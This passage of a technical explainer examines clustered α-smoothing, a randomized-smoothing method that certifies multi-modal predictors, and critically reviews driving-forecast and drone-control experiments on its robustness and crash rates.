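For a single box, they also give a closed formula that avoids the optimization, but it is much weaker because it assumes the worst case separately for every possible number of runs in the cell. For the "wait" box at r/σ = 0.25 with 30 runs, the formula cannot guarantee more than about 0.17, whatever the value of α. Minimizing over v′ directly gives 0.45 with α = 0.4.

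### Why the estimates need new runs

The user does not know v and b and has to estimate them by counting new outputs, not the ones used to fit the boxes. A box fitted tightly around 90% of the outputs in a cluster contains 90% of them by construction, whether or not it would contain a similar share of new ones.

The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose a box fits tightly around 360 outputs with 40 independent coordinates. A new output from the same distribution has a 359/361 chance of falling within the box's range in any one coordinate, but only a (359/361)⁴⁰ chance, about 0.80, of doing so in all 40. Real trajectories have strongly related coordinates, so the difference would be smaller, but the counts from the first batch would still be too high.

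Each cell needs a lower and an upper limit for v and a lower limit for b. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate these with Clopper-Pearson bounds and split the permitted failure probability equally among them, so that all the limits hold at once with the chosen confidence. Their drone experiment used 4,000 new runs and 94% confidence. With these settings and two cells, a cell share of 0.6 in the sample gives limits of about 0.58 and 0.62, and a box share of 0.54 gives a lower limit of 0.52. The worst-case share of hits at r/σ = 0.25 then falls from 0.64 to 0.60, so sampling error matters much less here than combining incompatible worst cases.

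### Mode probabilities can still change

A high certified probability means the output almost always falls in one of the boxes, but it does not guarantee which one. At r/σ = 0.5, an attack can move the probability of "turn" anywhere between 0.23 and 0.60. An output that usually fell in the "wait" box may then usually fall in the "turn" box, and both count as successes.

At the junction, this is the change that matters most for an automated car. A forecast of "turn" with probability 0.23 may require a different decision from one with probability 0.60, but the certificate for both boxes together is the same in either case. The user can report the limits on v′ next to the certificate, since the smoothed model returns each cell's average with probability exactly v′. The same limits apply to the unaveraged distribution of noisy outputs, and clustering and trimming do not narrow them.

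A user who needs to know all the possibilities should also skip the final random choice and read the list of averages with their shares. With 30 runs, the estimate of a true share of 0.4 has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The larger batch used for certification gives a more precise estimate.

Figueiredo and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to a controller's output at each time step, so it does not certify a whole flight. If each command falls in a box with probability 0.95 and the noise is independent from step to step, the probability that 20 commands all do so is only 0.36. Commands that are each inside a box can also alternate between two routes around an obstacle.

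### The cells must stay fixed

The theorem compares the smoothed model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, and the proof requires the same cells for both. But the algorithm builds the cells from outputs near one particular input. If the user builds new cells for every input, two nearby inputs can have different cells, and the theorem no longer applies to the procedure as a whole. For example, if the clustering finds two modes on the original input but only one on the altered input, the model uses ordinary α-smoothing on the altered input and may return an answer in the gap between the two modes.

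The user sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered. The user can build cells around this input and certify a radius r. If the attacker moved the input by at most r, then with these cells the smoothed output on the original input would also have fallen in the boxes with at least the certified probability. The guarantee does not determine which boxes the user would have drawn for the original input.

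This matters most for rare modes. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 5% of the noisy outputs for the original input. An attack with r/σ = 0.5 can reduce that share to 1.6%, or about 64 of 4,000 runs. A clustering algorithm may treat so few scattered outputs as outliers and draw no box around them. They then belong to the cell of the nearest box, where trimming usually removes them. The certificate for the remaining boxes is still valid, but the result doesn't show the user that the pedestrian might step into the road.

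Methods that choose a separate noise level σ for every input have a similar difficulty. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) showed that most earlier methods of this kind had no valid guarantee, and that σ can vary only slightly. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image whose top label has probability 0.999, a certificate cannot extend to a neighbouring input whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original. For larger images the limit rises to 99.4%.

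Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) solve the problem in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* by giving the classifier a memory. The classifier stores every input it has certified, along with the answer and the certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region but would get a different answer, the classifier returns the stored answer. In their experiments, they never found two overlapping certified regions with different answers.

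A predictor could likewise store its cells and reuse them for any input within the certified distance. This would make the procedure consistent, but the result would depend on the order of the inputs. If the altered input arrived first, its cells would become the reference for the original. The memory would also grow with use, and a car rarely sees almost the same input twice except in consecutive moments.

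A simpler solution is to fix the cells in advance. At the junction, a rule such as "negative outputs are turns and positive outputs are waits" is the same for every input, so the theorem applies directly. This works when the user knows the possible manoeuvres beforehand, but not for a drone that meets new arrangements of obstacles. Figueiredo and colleagues leave input-dependent cells to future work.

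### Dependence on the clustering

The theorem holds for any clustering, including a bad one. If the algorithm puts "turn" and "wait" in the same cluster, their shared box includes the gap between them, and the certificate can be strong for an implausible answer, as with the plain mean.

In the illustration in the paper by Figueiredo and colleagues, the base model, h_w(x) = wx, has three modes at x = 2, but the clustering divides the noisy outputs into only two cells. One cell therefore contains more than one mode, and its trimmed mean may fall between them. Whether this matters depends on how close the modes are and whether the outputs between them are acceptable.

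Splitting one mode into several clusters harms the answers less, since each average is still plausible, but it weakens the certificate. If the algorithm cuts the "wait" cell into two halves, each with probability 0.3 and 90% of its outputs in its box, the worst-case share at r/σ = 0.25 falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Figueiredo and colleagues note that more clusters can make the bound more conservative, so a highly multi-modal predictor may need a smaller radius or more noise.

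The user therefore has to check the clusters. For the drone, Figueiredo and colleagues used DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and needs a distance below which two points count as neighbours. If it found more than three clusters, they merged the smallest ones first. This limits the number of cells but can combine two unrelated rare modes. For driving, they instead used their knowledge of the task to sort the predicted paths into "stay" and "go" by where the car ended up.

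### Boxes and their limits

The regions have to be boxes because trimming works on one coordinate at a time. The values that remain in one coordinate may come from different runs than those that remain in another, so the average may combine parts of many outputs. If every remaining value is within the box's interval for its coordinate, the average is inside the box. This argument would not work for other shapes, such as a ball.

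The boxes must not overlap, which rules out some arrangements of modes. For example, two interlocking crescents are clearly separate, but no pair of boxes can enclose them without overlapping. This is less of a problem when the output has many coordinates, because two boxes are separate if their intervals in at least one coordinate do not overlap. The paths of a turning car and a waiting car may overlap for the first second, but their boxes are separate if the cars' final positions are far enough apart.

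A box also describes a mode more loosely when the output has many coordinates. If the output is a path, the box limits each position separately, so it can include a path that jumps from one edge of the box to the other at every step. Similarly, the corners of a box around a curved mode may contain outputs the model never predicts. Unless the boxes are small, guaranteeing that an answer is in a box is therefore weaker than guaranteeing that it is plausible.

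### Cost

With the drone's settings, one certified prediction takes 4,000 runs to build the cells, 4,000 to estimate the probabilities and 30 to calculate the answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs for each image, but they also certified radii of up to several times σ, which takes many more runs. A small controller can be run this many times for each prediction, but a large network that has to react at once may be too slow.

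Leaving out the certificate saves only about half of the runs, because prediction still requires the cells. If the cells are fixed in advance, a prediction takes only the 30 runs, and the user can certify the most important cases separately.

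## What do experiments on driving and flight show?

A certificate bounds how much an attack can change one prediction, but it does not show how well a smoothed model performs in use. Two papers from 2026 tested that performance on driving forecasts and drone control. Schumann and colleagues averaged forecasts over noisy inputs, and the averaged forecasts usually withstood attacks better than the original model's. Figueiredo and colleagues then found that clustered α-smoothing led to fewer dangerous decisions and crashes than the mean or α-smoothing. Part of that improvement may have simpler causes than preserving the modes.

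### Plain averaging in traffic

Schumann and colleagues used two sets of recordings. In L-GAP, recorded in a driving simulator, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In rounD, filmed at German roundabouts, a car tries to enter in front of one already on the roundabout. The turning or entering car is the attacker, and it alters its recent movements to distort the other car's forecast. The attack changes control inputs such as acceleration, so a car could still drive the altered path.

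The smoothed forecast is the mean of 20 forecasts from noisy copies of the recorded path. The noise takes one of two forms. Position noise shifts each recorded position separately, which can produce a jagged path that no car could follow. Control noise changes the control inputs and recalculates the path from them. The two prediction models needed different noise. Trajectron++ generally did better with position noise and ADAPT with control noise, and in both cases a noise level of 0.25 m usually worked best. The table gives the average displacement error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true positions, before and after smoothing with these settings:

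| Model and recordings | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 → 0.471 m | 0.663 → 0.637 m | 2.057 → 2.020 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 → 1.164 m | 1.867 → 1.509 m | 2.952 → 1.428 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 → 0.341 m | 4.989 → 1.405 m | 6.335 → 2.708 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 → 0.494 m | 0.655 → 0.541 m | 0.747 → 0.569 m |

Smoothing lowered the error under every attack in the table, but by widely varying amounts. The error of Trajectron++ hardly changed on L-GAP. On rounD, its error under the smallest attack fell by 72%, but its error without an attack almost tripled. With those changes, smoothing lowers the average error only if more than about 6% of inputs are attacked.

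The wrong kind of noise can greatly increase a model's error. With position noise of 0.25 m, ADAPT's error on unattacked rounD recordings rose from 0.537 m to 1.504 m, which is higher than the original model's error under any of the attacks. With control noise of 1 m, Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack on rounD doubled to 10.604 m. The table lists the settings that turned out best, so a developer with a new model would have to run a similar comparison first.

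Trajectron++ improved much more when smoothing was combined with training on noisy paths than with smoothing alone. With control noise of 0.25 m in both training and prediction, its error on rounD was 0.376 m without an attack and 0.487 m under the smallest attack. Schumann and colleagues did not test the noise-trained model without smoothing, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the training. On time series, Yoon and colleagues found that training on noise often helped more than smoothing.

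These results are empirical and not certified. An attack that moves all ten positions of a recorded path by 0.25 m has an ℓ2 norm of 0.79 m, more than three times the noise level. At that ratio, the shift bound allows an outcome's probability to fall from 0.5 to below 0.001.

The attack was also weaker than it could have been. An attacker who may move the path by up to 1 m can still choose any change of up to 0.5 m, so raising the limit cannot make a worst-case attack less damaging. Yet the smoothed ADAPT model's error on L-GAP fell from 1.558 m to 1.428 m when the limit rose from 0.5 m to 1 m. Schumann and colleagues take the flat errors as a sign that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to the size of the attack. That may be partly true, but the drop means the search missed more damaging changes.

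### What displacement error can miss

Displacement error cannot show whether smoothing has destroyed the modes, and it can even be lower for a forecast that has lost them. The average of several paths is never farther from the true path than those paths are on average. A smoothed model's error is therefore at most the average error of the forecasts it averages, even if the averaged path runs through an obstacle.

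In the two-mode example, a perfect model that draws each forecast from the true distribution has an average error of 3.06, because its draws often land in the wrong mode. A collapsed model that always outputs 0.6 has a lower average error, 2.88.

The figures from Schumann and colleagues are therefore good evidence that averaging brings attacked forecasts closer to the truth on average. Drivers in L-GAP choose between turning and waiting, but the figures do not show whether the averaged paths were turns, waits or something in between. Sorting the paths into those three groups would have shown this.

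### When should the car drive on?

Schumann and colleagues suggested α-smoothing as a next step. Figueiredo and colleagues tested it on L-GAP alongside the plain mean and their own clustered method. Their prediction model was TrajFlow, a normalizing flow that takes 18 numbers describing the turning car's recent accelerations and path curvature and returns 40 numbers giving its positions at 20 moments over the next two seconds.

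They turned each forecast into a decision. The oncoming automated car drives on if the predicted probability that the other car stays is above 95%, and otherwise it does not. The decision counts as risky if the automated car drives on and the recording shows that the other driver turned. The results for 200 randomly chosen inputs were as follows:

| Smoothing method | Risky decisions | Share of all 200 inputs |
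|---|---|---|
| Clustered α-smoothing | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mean (RS-Reg without trimming) | 15 | 7.5% |
| α-smoothing | 33 | 16.5% |

All three methods received the same inputs, and a difference as large as 5 versus 15 would occur by chance at most about 4% of the time.

α-smoothing did worst because it turns a majority into near certainty. Suppose the noisy forecasts give a 20% chance of a turn. With 30 runs and α = 0.4, trimming removes up to 12 "turn" outputs, and more than 12 occur only 0.3% of the time. The smoothed model then predicts "stay" with a probability above 99%, and the car drives on. Clustered smoothing keeps the 20% chance of a turn, so the predicted probability of staying is 80% and the car waits.

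The mean also hides the minority of "turn" outputs, but less completely. Those outputs pull the average end position away from the starting point, perhaps far enough that the forecast no longer counts as staying. This may be why the mean led to fewer risky decisions than α-smoothing. If so, the car was sometimes cautious because of an averaged path that nobody would drive.

### How much of the lower risk is caution?

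The risk rate is hard to interpret without the number of times each method chose to go, because a car that never goes would have a risk rate of zero. Figueiredo and colleagues do not report that number. They attribute the result to caution, since the clustered method leaves more uncertainty about what the other driver will do.

The 95% threshold allows a partial check of a model's probabilities. If they are accurate, the other driver should turn in fewer than 5% of the cases where the automated car drives on. Even if the car had driven on for all 200 inputs with α-smoothing, there should have been fewer than 10 risky decisions, but there were 33, so α-smoothing was badly overconfident. The 15 risky decisions with the mean are also more than expected, though chance could explain the difference if the car nearly always drove on.

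The clustered method's reliability depends on how many times the car drove on, and that number is missing. If the car drove on 100 times, 5 risky decisions is a 5% error rate, about what the threshold allows. If it drove on only 20 times, the error rate is 25%, and the method would be unreliable even though it stopped the car too often.

Excessive waiting is also dangerous. Schumann and colleagues note that early automated vehicles were often too cautious, which led other drivers to rear-end them. A fairer comparison would vary the threshold for each method and compare risk rates at the same number of "go" decisions. α-smoothing would probably still do badly, because its probabilities are so close to 100% that a stricter threshold would change few decisions.

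The 200 inputs were recordings that no attacker had altered. The test therefore shows how smoothing affects decisions in normal driving, but provides little evidence about robustness.

### The missing comparison

In the driving test, Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of drawing forecasts from the noisy predictor without averaging them. This alternative would probably have matched their method, because clustered smoothing keeps each mode's share of the noisy outputs. A user who counted the "stay" outputs would get almost the same probability and make almost the same decisions.

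The low risk rate is thus evidence for keeping both modes, but it does not show that averaging within each cluster helps. The comparison also omits the original TrajFlow model without noise. In one example, Figueiredo and colleagues found that noise on the input raised the predicted probability of a turn, so noise alone may account for some of the caution.

### Distance from the noisy predictor

The second driving test measured how far each method's forecasts were from the unaveraged noisy forecasts, again on 200 randomly chosen inputs. The average 2-Wasserstein distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 19% lower than for the mean (4.70) and 27% lower than for α-smoothing (5.18). The distances varied considerably between inputs, with standard deviations of 1.59, 2.09 and 2.19 respectively.

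This distance is measured from the noisy predictor's output, although Figueiredo and colleagues' abstract describes it as a distance to the "groundtruth distribution". The test therefore measures how much smoothing distorts the model's own forecasts and does not compare them with real drivers. If TrajFlow is wrong about how often drivers turn, a method can score well by preserving the error. Unaveraged sampling has a true distance of zero by definition, so no kind of averaging could do better on this measure.

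Unlike displacement error, the measure penalises lost modes. In the two-mode example, a method that always returns 0.6 is 2.95 away from the original distribution. A method that returns −3 or +3 with the right probabilities is only 0.3 away, because it loses only the spread within each mode.

With 40 coordinates, the lost spread within modes adds more to the distance. If each coordinate varies within a mode by about 0.6, removing that variation alone gives a distance of 0.6 × √40, or about 3.8. Distances estimated from a limited number of samples also tend to be too high in so many dimensions. The clustered method's 3.80 may therefore come mostly from narrower modes and sampling error, with few modes lost. Counting the forecasts in each mode would test this more directly.

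The measure also ranks the mean ahead of α-smoothing, because for a single answer the 2-Wasserstein distance equals the root-mean-square error, which is always lowest for the mean. The ranking therefore doesn't imply that the mean gives more plausible forecasts.

### A drone with two ways through

The flight test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, in a space 30 units long, 18 wide and 14 high. The drone had to reach a goal region at the far end without touching any of 14 box-shaped obstacles. At each step, the controller received the drone's position and velocity and set an acceleration between −4 and 4 along each axis. Small random changes to the velocity simulated wind. Each flight lasted at most 64 steps.

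The controller is a neural network trained by trial and error on 200,000 simulated flights, with rewards for approaching and reaching the goal and penalties for collisions. It outputs a mixture of two bell curves over possible commands and draws one command from it. At the start position used in the main test, each curve corresponds to a different gap between the obstacles.

For smoothing, Figueiredo and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.05 to the observation, with each coordinate scaled to a similar range, and took 30 commands per step. α-smoothing discarded 6 commands at each end and averaged the other 18. The clustered method trimmed the same fraction within each cluster. In the flights that the paper illustrates, 100 for each controller, the results were as follows:

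| Controller | Crashes in 100 flights | Mean acceleration | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36 | 5.61 | 9.18 |
| α-smoothing | 41 | 5.54 | 9.38 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 10 | 5.47 | 9.17 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The clustered controller needed no harsher manoeuvres than the others, so its commands should be no harder for a real drone to carry out.

A drop from 41 crashes to 10 is a reduction of 76%. The paper reports 81% in its abstract, which would leave about 8 crashes, and 90% in its conclusion, which would leave about 4. Figueiredo and colleagues also repeated the set of 100 flights 100 times, and one of the larger figures may be based on averages over those repetitions, but the two cannot both describe the same comparison. The clustered controller crashed far less often by any of these figures.

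The difference between 36 crashes for the base model and 41 for α-smoothing is small enough to be due to chance. If averaging had sent the drone straight at an obstacle at every step, nearly all of the α-smoothed flights would have crashed. The command probably has two modes at only some points in the flight. Once the drone has drifted towards one gap, the controller probably favours that gap strongly, so averaging does little harm.

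### Why did clustering beat the base model?

Crashes probably fell from 36 to 10 because the clustered method averages out random variation within each mode. The base controller draws its commands at random, and near an obstacle a command far from the centre of its mode can cause a crash. If about 15 of the 30 commands fall in a cluster, their average varies only about a quarter as much as a single command. Keeping both modes cannot explain the drop, because the base model has both modes too.

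Sampling without averaging would lack this benefit. The noise on the observation would add to the variation already in the commands, so the drone would probably crash at least as often as with the base model. Averaging within clusters therefore seems useful for the drone, though it was probably unnecessary for the driving decision.

But there is a way to remove the variation with less computation. The controller already calculates the centre and probability of each bell curve, so it could choose one of the two centres at random and use that as the command. This takes one run of the network, without noise or clustering. Figueiredo and colleagues did not test it. If the drone also crashed about 10 times in 100 with this method, the remaining reason to smooth its controller would be robustness to attacks and sensor errors.

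The clustered controller crashed in only 10 of 100 flights, so it cannot often have switched between the two gaps. It probably settles on one gap soon after the start.

Figueiredo and colleagues also compared command distributions at 10,000 positions and velocities drawn at random from the space outside the obstacles. They counted a state as multi-modal if the less likely mode had a probability of at least 20% and the modes were at least 1.5 apart. In those states, the average 2-Wasserstein distance from the base controller was 2.49 for α-smoothing and 1.49 for the clustered method, or 40% less. In states with one mode, the two methods performed about equally well, as expected.

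This result supports the explanation that α-smoothing fails by mixing modes. The comparison is also fairer than in the driving test, because it is with the controller's output on the clean observation. However, a drone in flight does not visit states uniformly at random, so the average distance does not measure how often the modes matter on the way to the goal.

### An attack on the drone's observations

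In another test, an attacker altered the controller's observations at every step but left the drone's true position unchanged. The attacker knew each controller fully and searched for the alteration that would most reduce the expected value of the next command, measured by the progress it would bring and an estimate of future rewards. The search ran for 40 steps from each of three starting points.

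The attacks had lengths of up to 0.05, equal to the noise level. An attack of length 0.03 on a single coordinate can make the drone appear 0.45 units too far along the corridor or misstate one velocity by 0.21. Figueiredo and colleagues report that, at the start position, the clustered controller kept its main modes under attacks of this length. But the shift bound allows a mode's probability to move from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.27 and 0.73, so an attacker may still have considerable influence over which gap the drone takes.

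The search may also be less effective against the clustered controller than against the others. It follows gradients, but each command is assigned entirely to one cluster, so a gradient can fail to show that a slightly larger change would move many commands into the other cluster. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had seemed strong for a similar reason. An attack that tries many random changes without gradients would be a useful check.

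### How far do the results carry?

The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the driving and flight results come from a single group. The code for both is public, so others can easily repeat the tests. The unexplained difference between 81% and 90% is a good reason to do so.

The clustered method has been tested on only two tasks, and the modes were easy to find in both. A hand-written rule was enough to group the driving paths, and the drone's controller was designed with two bell curves. Finding the modes could be harder when forecasting the paths of several cars at a crowded crossing, where there may be many more combinations of manoeuvres, overlapping clusters and no rule available in advance.

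For 20 driving inputs, Figueiredo and colleagues calculated the certified probability that a smoothed forecast falls in boxes drawn around 85% of each cluster. This probability fell as the radius grew and rose with more trimming, as the theorem predicts. For the drone, the certified probability fell faster with the radius for the clustered method than for α-smoothing, although the clustered controller crashed far less often. α-smoothing can have the stronger certificate because its region may include commands between the two gaps. Neither certificate covers a whole flight, so the evidence for safer flight comes only from the simulations.
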